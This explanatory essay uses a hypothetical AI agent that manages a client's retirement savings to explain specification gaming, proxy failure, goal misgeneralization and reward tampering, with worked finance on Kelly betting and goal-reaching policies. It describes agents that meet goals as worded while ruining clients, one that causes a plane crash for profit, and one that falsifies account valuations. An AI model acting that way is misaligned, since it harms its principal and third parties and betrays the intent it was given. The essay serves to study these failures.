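# Instructions met to the letter but not in purpose: the example of an AI agent managing retirement savings

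## What happens in the retirement example?

The retirement example is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI to do what people intend. A woman asks an AI agent to manage her savings for retirement. The agent meets its goal as worded, but she ends up without the secure old age she had in mind. John Nay (2023) tells the story in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* to illustrate what he calls the goal specification problem. Nobody can list in advance every action they would welcome from an AI system in every situation, so any instruction leaves gaps. Nay thinks legal standards could help, because these broad duties, whose meaning courts have worked out case by case, can convey more of a person's intention than ordinary wording does.

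The retirement example is hypothetical. Nay did not build an investing agent, and the experiment in his paper tests whether language models can judge conduct described in court opinions. The example is still worth reading closely because Nay states two of the goals precisely enough for anyone to work out what a perfect investor would do under them.

### Three versions of one agent

Nay calls the client H and the agent FAI. FAI is a large language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on much of the Internet, and it was trained further to build and manage complicated portfolios. In simulation it achieves the best long-run risk-adjusted returns over many time horizons, starting sums and types of asset, so its designers let it invest without supervision. H asks it to build and manage a portfolio that will "optimize my wealth for retirement", which is roughly what people ask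 of human advisers every day.

The first version of FAI maximises expected wealth, which is the average of the possible final sums weighted by their probabilities. On that measure, a coin toss between nothing and two million dollars is worth the same as a certain million, though the two are very different to someone who has to live on the money. FAI chooses what Nay calls an "incredibly risky" strategy over others with a lower expected return but a better chance of covering H's necessities. Nay doesn't describe the strategy or how it turned out, and he doesn't need to, because even if the gamble paid off, FAI staked money that H could not afford to lose.

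H said "optimize" and explained what the money was for, but she never used the word "expected". The agent's objective omits her purpose, and Nay does not comment on the omission.

The designers sensibly change the agent's goal to maximising the probability of "a minimum comfortable amount of wealth at retirement", and they produce much more synthetic training data so that it meets a wider range of strategies. A more capable release, FAI 2.0, takes on the next client. Her wealth compounds for years, but when she retires she discovers that she is rich only "on paper", because selling her holdings, or trading them for things she needs, would reduce their value to almost nothing.

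The story is slightly inconsistent about FAI's goal. Nay writes that FAI earned its reward for H's wealth "steadily increasing and compounding", but the goal as worded is the probability of reaching a minimum. An agent that cared only about the minimum would have no use for growth beyond it. The inconsistency matters little because both targets count quoted wealth, and the problem is in the quote. Still, anyone who wants to analyse the goal as worded has to set the reward for growth aside.

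Nay then adds a darker case, in which an agent seeks to maximise H's wealth by betting against securities that a plane crash will hurt, then causing the crash. This client may well receive money she can spend, but the crash harms strangers.

For the third version, H keeps the goal of a comfortable minimum and adds "and serve as a fiduciary to me". A fiduciary is someone legally obliged to act with loyalty and care in another's interest. Nay asks the reader to assume that research has by then shown that language models understand such standards and comply with them across a wide range of simulated situations. FAI 3.0 then pursues H's goals as she meant them, but this outcome depends on that assumption.

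Nay credits the idea for the story to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. Christiano's post lists pairs of goals, one easy to measure and the other hard, such as wealth on paper and effective control over resources, reported crime and actual crime, or persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. He was writing about the drift of whole societies rather than one saver's portfolio. He expected people to cope for a while by spotting each failure, improving the measure and adding restrictions, until the systems grew too complex for human reasoning to keep up. Nay's designers are somewhere in the middle of that cycle, repeatedly failing, rewording and retraining, and the fiduciary instruction is Nay's attempt to get out of it.

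### The terms

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) compares the difficulty of instructing machine learning systems to a problem economists study, in which the agent's understanding or incentives differ from the principal's. In the retirement example, H is the principal and FAI is the agent.

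A proxy objective is a stated or measurable goal that stands in for what the principal values. Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants, the design specification is the proxy that goes into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the second client, the ideal is that she can pay her way through old age, the design is a high probability of a certain sum, and the revealed specification is a portfolio she can't sell. Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake, since designers have to give the system some written goal, and a proxy often works well enough. Predicting the next word of a text, for instance, turned out to be a powerful proxy for giving sensible answers.

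The literal instruction is the goal as worded, without the purpose and limits the speaker took for granted. H took for granted that she would be able to spend the money and that nobody would die for it.

A reward function scores each outcome or action, and designers build or train the agent to raise that score. Nay holds that every such function is a proxy, because a complete one would have to rank every action in every possible state of H's balance sheet, the market and the wider world. He allows an exception for very simple financial agreements, whose terms people can write out in full, but managing someone's savings for decades is not that simple.

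The central term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking. FAI 2.0 clearly fits the definition. The plane crash fits it only if the "intended outcome" includes limits that H never voiced. It surely should include them, though a literal reader could not learn that from her instruction.

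You can't tell whether an agent has gamed its goal by how odd its solution looks. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both are surprising solutions to a stated goal and lie on a spectrum, and the DeepMind researchers say they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the rest. A strange-looking portfolio could likewise be skilful or exploit a loophole, and which it is depends only on the client's purpose.

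Proxy failure, the broader term, covers any case in which pursuing a proxy stops serving, or harms, what the proxy stood for. Christiano speaks of proxies that "come apart". If a saver holds ordinary listed shares, the balance on her statement is a good guide to what she can spend. It stops being one when an agent that looks only at the balance fills the account with assets nobody will buy.

People worried about this problem long before the current terms for it existed. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". He imagined a bottle factory, set to maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles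 before he learns that he should have stopped it.

### Failures with other causes

An agent can leave a client poor in several ways that don't involve exploiting the wording of a goal, and the remedies differ.

An agent can lose H's savings through plain incompetence. Suppose it learned to invest from simulations with low interest rates, and rates then rise far above anything it saw in training. It trades erratically, selling after every fall and buying after every rise, and H loses half her savings. This agent does badly by its own objective as well as by hers. But a loss alone doesn't prove incompetence, since the first version of FAI could lose everything on a bet that was correct for an agent maximising expected wealth. A better test is whether more skill would help the client. It would help the erratic trader's client, but if an agent is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, more skill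 would not help its client and may hurt her. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan ahead using a biased internal measure of reward, noting that a better model of the world lets them plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses "misalignment" for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developers' intent. It uses "mistake" for harm that the system did not know it would cause, such as burning out a power line that it did not know needed maintenance. The paper defines "know" very broadly, to include whatever is present in the training process as well as in the system. If FAI 2.0's reward counted quoted value as wealth, the cause of the harm was present in training, and the case is misalignment by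 the paper's definition. This is true whether or not FAI 2.0 had worked out that the holdings were unsellable, which Nay never says.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot always visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding every obstacle while its score fell further below zero. This fits the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization because the agent still had the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fitted some other goal.

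The retirement equivalent would start from a flawless reward, such as one that measured H's real ability to pay her bills. In every simulation, a well-run fund happens to hold what a saver like H should hold, and the agent learns to copy the fund. After deployment, the fund changes managers and begins to speculate. The agent goes on copying it competently, so its score falls and H is worse off. In specification gaming, the score would stay high while H suffered.

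More varied training can fix this kind of failure. In another of the 2022 experiments, agents trained only on short games, where monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer games that included quiet stretches did not. Extra training data was also half of what Nay's designers tried for FAI 2.0, but it could not have saved the second client, because more simulations don't change a score that treats quoted value as wealth. The first version is less clear-cut. Nay remarks that its risky strategy was "never witnessed during training", and FAI had trained on risk-adjusted returns, so some misgeneralization may have been at work alongside the badly chosen goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have an imperfectly specified goal and also generalise badly from it. But the goal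 of expected wealth is enough to explain the gamble.

The remaining case is tampering with the measuring device. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between an agent altering the reward function itself and corrupting the information it receives. Their example of corrupted information is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. A financial agent would do the same if it broke into the system that values H's account and entered a larger number. H's statement would then be false, whereas the second client's statement, as far as Nay tells it, was accurate about quoted prices but useless as a guide to what she could spend.

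Researchers do not agree on where to draw this last line. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as part of the specification gaming problem. Everitt and colleagues at first exclude gaming from their subject, then describe corrupting the reward function's input as one variety of gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The line is even harder to draw in markets. Suppose FAI 2.0 got its results by buying so much of a thinly traded share that its own orders pushed up the quoted price. The trades and quotes would all be genuine, yet the agent would have weakened the link between the quote and what H could get for her shares. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when an agent pushes that kind of link outside the range its designers intended, so this probably qualifies by their test. Nay doesn't say how his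 agent made its paper fortune, so the second version could fall on either side of the line.

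## What does an agent do when told to maximise expected wealth?

The agent borrows as much as anyone will lend and invests the money in whatever pays more, on average, than the loan costs. Nay says only that the first version of his agent took extreme risks, but a very simple market shows why it would, and how badly H would probably do.

### A market with one stock and one safe account

Suppose H has $500,000 and will retire in ten years. A safe account pays 2% a year. The agent can also buy a stock, which can be thought of as a fund that tracks the whole market. The stock's average price grows at 6% a year, called its drift. Its volatility, which measures how widely a year's return tends to swing, is 16%. All rates compound continuously. The agent chooses f, the share of H's wealth it holds in stock, and trades constantly to keep that share fixed. At f = 1, everything is in stock. At f =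 5, the agent starts by borrowing $2 million at 2%, adds it to H's $500,000 and holds $2.5 million of stock.

*The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) calls this the standard minimal model of a portfolio, and *Leverage efficiency* (Peters and Adamou, 2011) uses it too. The numbers here are round but plausible. A 2017 revision of *Leverage efficiency* fitted the model to six decades of prices for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found a volatility of 15.7% and a drift 2.9 points above the safe rate. The gap of 4 points assumed here therefore somewhat favours stock. The model also favours borrowing, since it assumes cheap loans, no trading costs and no sudden crashes.

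Each dollar in stock earns 4 points more, on average, than a dollar in the account. H's average wealth therefore grows at a rate of 0.02 + 0.04f a year, and after ten years (exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power that follows):

mean final wealth = 500,000 · exp[(0.02 + 0.04f) · 10]

The mean is a poor guide to what a single saver will get, because gains and losses multiply. A portfolio that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up 1% down. Make the swings five times as large, a gain of 50% and then a loss of 50%, and it ends up 25% down, so the damage grows with the square of the swing. In this market the damage comes to half the square of the portfolio's volatility, (0.16f)²/2, which is 0.0128f² a year. The logarithm of H's final wealth follows a bell curve centred on the growth that remains after that deduction. Half the outcomes lie on either side of the centre, which gives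 the median:

median final wealth = 500,000 · exp[(0.02 + 0.04f − 0.0128f²) · 10]

| Share in stock (f) | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending below $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $611,000 | $611,000 | 0% |
| 1 | $911,000 | $802,000 | 18% |
| 1.56 | $1.14 million | $835,000 | 26% |
| 5 | $4.5 million | $184,000 | 65% |
| 10 | $33 million | $92 | 96% |

An agent that maximises only mean wealth has no best choice of f here, because each extra unit of f multiplies the mean by about 1.5. Median wealth peaks at about f = 1.56 and then falls. At about f = 3.1 the median is no better than the safe account, and above about f = 3.6 it is less than H started with. Only a lender's refusal would stop the agent from raising f, and that would be a worse result by the agent's measure because it would limit mean wealth.

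### Where the average comes from

At f = 10, H has about one chance in 175 of ending with the mean of $33 million or more, and those outcomes supply over 99% of the mean. Half of the mean comes from outcomes in which she ends up with more than $12 trillion, which have a probability of about one in five million. The calculation includes these outcomes even though no market would really pay one saver such a sum.

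Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, describes the expected value as an average over parallel universes, and points out that an investor lives in only one. If many savers in unrelated markets pooled their money, each could receive close to the expected value. But a financial agent's clients all face the same market, so a crash that ruins one of them will ruin the rest.

The risk of losing everything, which leveraged savers face in a more realistic market, does not deter the agent either. Peters and Adamou ran constant-leverage portfolios through the actual daily prices of the S&P 500. Any portfolio with f of 4.89 or more lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by about 20% in a day, so the portfolios in the last two rows of the table would have ended at zero. An agent that maximises expected wealth averages ruin with the other possible outcomes, and large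 enough gains in those outcomes can outweigh it.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, described a gambler who receives tips over a private wire before the bookmakers know the results. The tips are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the bets pay even money. The gambler maximises his expected capital by betting everything every time, but Kelly noted that this would be "little comfort", because after many bets he would probably be broke. If the tips are right 60% of the time, ten such bets multiply his expected capital by about six but leave only a 0.6% chance that he has any money.

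An agent can also learn this kind of behaviour through training. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which an agent starts with 100 and stakes some fraction of its wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails takes away 40%. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but a head and a tail together turn 100 into 90, and in a simulation all ten randomly chosen agents ended near zero. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, usually aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards. Baumann and colleagues report that when researchers trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, on the game, it learned to bet less disastrously than staking everything but still finished with less than it started with. This is only one algorithm in a toy game, though the game is about as simple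 as investing can get.

Maximising an expected value can be sensible. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. Because his gains add up instead of multiplying, and no loss can reduce his later bets, he should take the highest expected payoff every week. H's savings, by contrast, are a single pot that has to last through every year, so a loss in one year leaves less to invest in later years.

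### Diminishing marginal utility

The usual explanation of what the agent has missed dates from 1738, when *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954) first appeared in Latin. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or twenty thousand ducats, which gives it an expected value of ten thousand. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be right to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the money would do for each of them.

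Each further dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. Bernoulli proposed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Under this rule, even a fair bet lowers expected utility. For a player with 100 ducats, staking 50 on a fair coin toss is as bad as losing about 13 ducats for certain, while for a player with 200 it is as bad as losing about 6. In the English translation, Bernoulli says that someone who stakes his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the prize.

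In H's market, the average logarithm of her final wealth equals the logarithm of her median final wealth. A saver with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would therefore value the f = 10 portfolio the same as a guaranteed $92, even though the portfolio's mean is $33 million.

Not everyone's needs follow a smooth curve. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom. The second two thousand may matter more to him than the first. Bernoulli treated such cases as rare exceptions. A saver aiming for a fixed sum is a little like the prisoner, and Nay's designers turn to that kind of goal next.

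### The Kelly rule, and whether H should follow it

Kelly reached the same logarithm without any appeal to how people value money. He asked what fraction of his capital the gambler should bet for it to grow fastest in the long run. For even-money bets the answer is 2q − 1, or a fifth of his capital when the tips are right 60% of the time. In the coin game of Baumann and colleagues the same reasoning gives a stake of a quarter, at which typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round instead of shrinking by 5%. For H the Kelly share is the stock's drift above the safe rate divided by the square of its volatility:

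f = 0.04 / 0.16² = 1.56

The median peaks at this share. Borrowing to invest has been less profitable in the real market. The best constant share in Peters and Adamou's S&P 500 data was 1.17, and it fell to 1.00 once they included realistic interest and trading costs.

Peters comes close to saying that the Kelly share is the right answer. He treats the growth rate over time as a sensible starting point for any investor, whatever their taste for risk, though he allows that personal preferences can improve on it. Kelly proved that in a game that never ends, someone who bets the Kelly share will eventually get ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction, and will stay ahead. But he conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right share depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune.

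The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic, and that it does not guarantee a larger retirement fund than other strategies, however long the run of investments. Ziemba (2016) defends the rule in practice but accepts both points in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. He simulated a run of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, a thousand times from a starting sum of 1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with about 17,000 and the unluckiest with 18.

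H's own figures support Samuelson. After ten years, the Kelly share has only about a 56% chance of being ahead of a plain all-stock portfolio, and she would have to wait more than 1,300 years for that chance to reach 95%. Kelly's theorem holds only in the long run, which is too long to help someone with a retirement date.

How much risk H should take depends on how much she dislikes it. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites a theorem of the economist Robert Merton that, for every utility function in a broad family called the power functions, the best share is a fixed multiple of the Kelly share. In H's market, the best share is 1.56 divided by a number that measures her aversion to risk. That number is 1 for Bernoulli's logarithm. A more cautious saver whose number is 2 would hold half the Kelly share, about 0.78, which lowers her median from $835,000 to $772,000 and her chance of ending below $500,000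 from 26% to 14%. Ziemba thinks half Kelly adds a lot of security for the growth it gives up, and Nielsen considers the full rule too aggressive for most real investors. An agent that maximises expected wealth is completely indifferent to risk, so its number is 0, and dividing by 0 gives no finite share.

### When borrowing helps a retiree

*A 4% withdrawal rate for retirement spending* (Thomas, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that the agent's mistake was to borrow. Thomas used American stock and bond returns to simulate thirty-year retirements, rebalancing each portfolio monthly and raising the retiree's spending by 0.3% a month. The simulations without borrowing start every January from 1871 to 1995. The first with borrowing starts in 1934, because Thomas had no earlier interest rates for loans.

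A portfolio without borrowing counts as a failure if it runs out of money within thirty years. A leveraged portfolio counts as a failure if it loses an amount equal to the retiree's initial wealth, at which point a broker would normally demand more money or sell the holdings.

| Portfolio | Failures without borrowing | Failures with borrowing (leverage ratio in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% stocks, 40% bonds | 48% | 2% (3.05), 3% (4.38) |
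| All stocks | 46% | 0% (1.65), 5% (2.40) |
| All bonds | 65% | 5% (3.14), 19% (2.33) |

The retirees who borrowed to invest also spent more. With the mixed portfolio, they withdrew 7.7% or 12% of their initial wealth in the first year, depending on their leverage, compared with 5.4% without borrowing.

These results are less impressive than they look. The failure rates without borrowing are high largely by design, since Thomas's formula is meant to use up the money in about thirty years and so should fail roughly half the time. The leveraged simulations leave out the years before 1934, and Thomas acknowledges that stocks did relatively well afterwards. He priced the loans at around the rate the US government pays on three-month debt, which is less than an ordinary retiree would pay. He also tested the leverage ratios on the same price history he had used to calculate them. He calls the failures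 of the leveraged mixed portfolios temporary because he assumes the retiree would find some cash to see the portfolio through, but the loss would be permanent if the broker sold everything instead.

Even so, the study makes it hard to say that a retiree should never borrow, and the Kelly share of 1.56 in H's market also involves borrowing. Thomas argues for limited leverage, favouring ratios of about 1.6 to 3.1 for portfolios made up mostly of stocks. His formula has a best ratio because leverage multiplies the average return by the ratio but multiplies the variance, the square of the volatility, by the ratio squared. An agent that maximises expected wealth ignores the variance, so it would keep borrowing past both the Kelly share and Thomas's range.

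Banning borrowing would not fix the goal either. In H's market the agent would stop at f = 1, which might suit her. But in a market with thousands of shares, it would put all her savings into the one with the highest expected return. According to Peters, Harry Markowitz, whose work in the 1950s founded modern portfolio theory, rejected the goal because the portfolio with the highest expected return is likely to be poorly diversified.

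## What does an agent do when told to maximise the chance of reaching a set sum?

The agent turns H's savings into something close to one large bet that pays either the set sum or nothing. In the simple market of one stock and one safe account, a perfect agent told to aim for $1 million in ten years reaches it about 86% of the time and loses all her savings the other 14%.

Nay's story does not include an agent gambling to reach the minimum. His second client's trouble is that she can't sell her holdings. The gamble follows from the designers' second wording of the goal, and it would happen even if H could sell every holding at its quoted price.

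### Bold play

Suppose a gambler has $500, needs $1,000 by morning, and can only get it by playing roulette. On an American wheel, a bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. If she bets $10 at a time until she either has $1,000 or goes broke, her chance of success is about half of one per cent. With $100 bets it is 37%, and if she stakes the whole $500 on one spin it is 47%. Smaller bets lower her chance because she has to make more of them, and the house has an edge on each one.

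The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that in a game like this no betting system beats bold play. A bold player stakes everything she has on each bet, unless a smaller stake would be enough to reach the goal. With $600 she would stake $400, because winning more than that is no use to her.

In a game that favours the player and has no time limit, she should make small bets. If red came up 60% of the time, a patient gambler betting $10 at a time would be almost certain to reach $1,000. The market also favours H, but small bets may not add up to $1 million by her retirement date, so an agent maximising her chance of reaching that sum has reason to take some larger risks.

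### Browne's theorem

The best strategy for a favourable market with a deadline comes from Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, who extended earlier results for a single investment to a market with any number of stocks. For H, the highest chance that any strategy can achieve is:

best chance = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w / g) + θ√τ)

Here w is H's wealth now and τ is the number of years left. The discounted goal, g, is the sum that would grow to $1 million in the safe account by the deadline. θ is the stock's excess return per unit of risk, which is its drift above the safe rate divided by its volatility. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, which gives the z for a given probability.

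With ten years left and a safe rate of 2%, g is $818,731. H's $500,000 is 61.1% of g, and Φ⁻¹(0.611) is 0.281. θ is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25, so θ√10 is 0.791. The two terms add up to 1.072, and Φ(1.072) is 0.858.

If the stock had no advantage over the safe account, θ would be zero and the formula would reduce to w / g, or 61%. This is the best chance a gambler could get with fair bets. The other 25 percentage points come from the stock's advantage over ten years.

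### Why the best policy is a digital option

Browne showed that the best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. H's contract would cost $500,000 and pay $1 million if the stock ends the ten years at 93% of today's price or higher.

The goal depends only on whether H reaches $1 million. Any money beyond that doesn't raise the probability, so the agent never pays for an outcome in which she has more. Falling just short is no better than having nothing, so if H is going to miss, the agent may as well leave her with zero and spend her savings on outcomes in which she succeeds. It then has to choose those outcomes.

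A dollar paid only if the market does badly works as insurance, so it costs more, relative to its probability, than a dollar paid only if the market does well. The agent therefore buys H her million in the outcomes where the stock ends highest and works downwards until the $500,000 runs out, which happens at the outcome where the stock ends at 93% of today's price.

The seller of an option can hedge it by trading the stock, so the option's price does not depend on the stock's expected growth rate. The price is calculated as if the stock grew at only the safe rate of 2%. At that rate the stock would end above the 93% level 61% of the time, and 61% of $1 million, discounted for ten years, is $500,000. At the stock's actual expected growth rate of 6%, it ends above that level 86% of the time.

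The agent doesn't have to find a seller, because it can produce the same payoff by trading. In Nielsen's restatement of the policy, the amount of stock to hold at any moment works out as:

stock held = g · φ(ν) / (σ√τ), where ν = Φ⁻¹(w / g)

φ(ν) is the height of the bell curve at ν, and σ is the stock's volatility. At the start this comes to about $620,000 of stock, or 1.24 times H's wealth. That is less than the Kelly share of 1.56, and anyone looking over the agent's shoulder would see an adviser who was a bit aggressive but hardly reckless.

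The agent's next move depends on the market. If H has $800,000 with five years left, the agent holds only about $490,000 of stock and keeps the rest in safe assets. If her savings have instead fallen to $300,000, it holds about $920,000 of stock, about three times her savings. The agent borrows more after such losses, whereas a cautious adviser might well cut risk.

### Would H choose it?

| Strategy | Chance of reaching $1 million | Median final wealth | One outcome in twenty is at or below |
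|---|---|---|---|
| Safe account | 0% | $611,000 | $611,000 |
| Steady 60% stock, 40% safe | 16% | $741,000 | $450,000 |
| All stock | 33% | $802,000 | $349,000 |
| Browne's policy | 86% | $1 million | $0 |

Browne's policy is by far the best at meeting the goal as worded. The best constant share, which is about twice H's wealth in stock, reaches $1 million only 42% of the time. Browne's policy more than doubles that rate by changing the share as her wealth changes.

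The policy gives H about a one in seven chance of retiring with nothing. With the steady mix she usually misses the goal, but she has a 95% chance of ending with more than $450,000. If she draws 4% a year, she would get $18,000 a year from $450,000 and $40,000 from $1 million. The gap between those incomes is large, but for someone with no other means, the gap between $18,000 and nothing is surely larger. A client with a generous pension might reasonably choose the policy for its 86% chance of reaching the goal. H needs this money for necessities, so she would probably prefer the mix, or all stock if she can tolerate the swings in value.

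The policy is exactly right for some people. Bernoulli's prisoner needs a fixed sum to buy his freedom and gains nothing from having almost enough. A patient who needs the full price of an operation is in much the same position. The policy is wrong for H only because "comfortable" is a matter of degree and the threshold turned it into a yes or no.

The harm depends on the minimum the designers set. If it is $600,000, the agent puts everything in the safe account, which will pay $611,000, and H runs no risk. At $700,000, the best chance of reaching the minimum is 97%, with a 3% chance of ruin. At $2 million, the best chance is 61%, and H loses everything in the other 39% of cases. The instruction becomes more dangerous as the designers raise their idea of comfort, and they can't tell from its wording when the minimum is high enough to cause harm.

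### One month before retirement

The policy looks strangest when the deadline is close and the result is still open. With one month left, the formula gives:

| H's wealth | Stock held | Multiple of wealth | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $7.5 million | 25 | 33% |
| $600,000 | $8.3 million | 14 | 63% |
| $900,000 | $3.8 million | 4.2 | 91% |
| $990,000 | $490,000 | 0.5 | 99% |
| $998,335 or more | $0 | 0 | 100% |

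If H has $600,000 a month before she retires, the agent borrows $7.7 million to buy stock, though most people in her position would want to keep what they had. A month in the safe account would leave her with about $601,000, which misses the target and so counts the same as ending with nothing. If she still has $600,000 on the last trading day, the agent holds about $38 million of stock.

H enters the last month with between $50,000 and $950,000 in only about 7% of cases, because by then the stock is usually well above or below the 93% level. Someone testing the agent on a few dozen simulated careers might therefore see the gamble only once or twice.

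The agent also behaves oddly once H has enough to reach the goal through the safe account alone, as the last row of the table shows. It sells all her stock and never takes another risk. The new wording does stop the agent from borrowing at every level of wealth, as the agent that maximised expected wealth would have done. But if strong returns bring H to the discounted goal after three years, the agent keeps her out of stocks for the remaining seven.

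### What the goal leaves out

Krabichler and Wunsch (2021) write in *Hedging Goals* that an agent told to maximise its chance of reaching a set sum applies more and more leverage as the deadline approaches, and ends in either success or bankruptcy. The agent is indifferent to the size of a miss, because "a goal missed by a hair's breadth is still a goal missed". Krabichler and Wunsch consider this indifference a major drawback in practice.

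The paper's own example involves no borrowing. An investor wants a specific return over one period, and a bank account pays very slightly less. The alternative is a share in a start-up, which will leave her with either about 2.7 times her goal or about 0.37 times it. A practical adviser would tell her to use the bank and accept the tiny shortfall. But the bank alone cannot reach the goal, so an agent maximising the probability of reaching it must put some of her money in the start-up.

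The goal also leaves open how much the agent should invest in the start-up. If keeping all her money in the bank would leave her 1% short of the target, putting 0.6% of it in the start-up is enough to reach the target when the start-up succeeds. Putting in all of it gives exactly the same probability of reaching the target, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller stake. A goal that took into account how far she fell short would at least distinguish between the two.

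Liang, Strub and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal*, also rewarded investors for reaching the goal early. They simulated investors who start with 60% of the sum they need and have ten years to reach it. These investors get some credit for a partly funded goal, yet they still split into a large group that reaches the goal and a smaller one that ends with less than a fifth of the sum. The more the investors value speed, the more of them end up in the smaller group.

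The same paper reports that an investor with a goal may hold more stock when the stock's expected return falls, whereas an ordinary investor would hold less. If safe assets can never reach the target, a worse market leaves the investor with fewer ways to reach it, and a larger gamble may be the best one left.

### What the theorem assumes

Browne's formula assumes that the agent trades continuously, knows how the stock behaves and can borrow any amount, that prices never jump, and that trading is free. If all of this holds, H can lose everything but can never end up in debt, because the agent sells as prices fall and holds no stock by the time her wealth reaches zero.

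Real prices can jump, as they did in October 1987, when the market fell by 20% in a day. If the agent held $8.3 million of stock against H's $600,000, a fall of that size would lose her about $1.7 million and leave her owing her lenders $1.1 million. Krabichler and Wunsch note that anyone who copies the option by trading at intervals risks losing far more than the original stake, because the required holding has no upper limit near the deadline. Trading costs add to the losses.

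When there is only one stock, an agent with the wrong estimate of its drift still makes the right trades, provided that the stock does beat the safe account. This is because, as Browne pointed out, the drift does not appear in the trading rule. The drift does, however, change the chance of success. If the stock's advantage is 2 points a year instead of 4, the agent trades in the same way and reaches the goal 75% of the time. If there is no advantage, the figure is 61%. H could therefore accept a risk of ruin believing it to be one in seven when it is really one in four, and the agent's trades would not reveal the error.

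The agent does need to know the volatility. With several stocks, it also needs to know the drifts, because the option is then on the growth-optimal, or Kelly, portfolio for that market.

### What borrowing limits change

No lender would advance H $7.7 million against $600,000, so it matters how much of the gambling survives a limit.

If the agent can't borrow, it could follow a simple rule: hold only stock until H has enough for the safe account to reach $1 million, then sell everything. This succeeds about 52% of the time, compared with 33% if the agent holds the stock for the full ten years. The best policy without borrowing does at least as well as the simple rule. Under that rule, half of the clients who miss the goal still retire with more than about $570,000. This is far better for H than unlimited borrowing, even though the agent's score is much lower.

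If the agent can hold stock worth up to twice the client's wealth, and always holds the maximum until the goal is safe, it succeeds 71% of the time. But of the clients who miss the goal, half now end up with less than about $330,000. Each increase in the limit can raise the chance of success while making the failures worse, and an agent that considers only that chance would always favour a higher limit.

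Limits matter most near the deadline. Nielsen notes that without a limit, the chance of success as the deadline nears approaches the fraction of the goal that the client already has, so H with $600,000 has roughly a 60% chance up to the last moment. With any finite limit, that chance falls to zero. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, cap the stock holding at five times wealth and say that this rules out the gambling effect near the deadline. They also confirm numerically that the best achievable chance approaches the value given by Browne's formula as the cap rises from two to five to ten.

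The agent can still do a lot of harm if its stock holdings are capped at five times H's savings. With $600,000 and a month left, it could hold $3 million of stock throughout the month, which gives about a 2.5% chance of reaching $1 million and about a 5% chance of losing a third or more of H's savings. The agent will choose the stock because the safe account gives no chance of reaching $1 million.

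Campbell and colleagues find similar risk-taking in a model where households have two goals, covering an emergency that costs about $30,000 and saving for retirement. Each goal counts only if the household can pay for it in full. Households just short of the emergency sum hold the most stock the model allows, five times their wealth, then cut back sharply once they can cover it. At higher levels of wealth, households with less time until retirement take more risk. The researchers point out that several automated advice services already organise portfolios around separate goals such as retirement and emergencies, but do not claim that these services maximise the probability of success as their model does.

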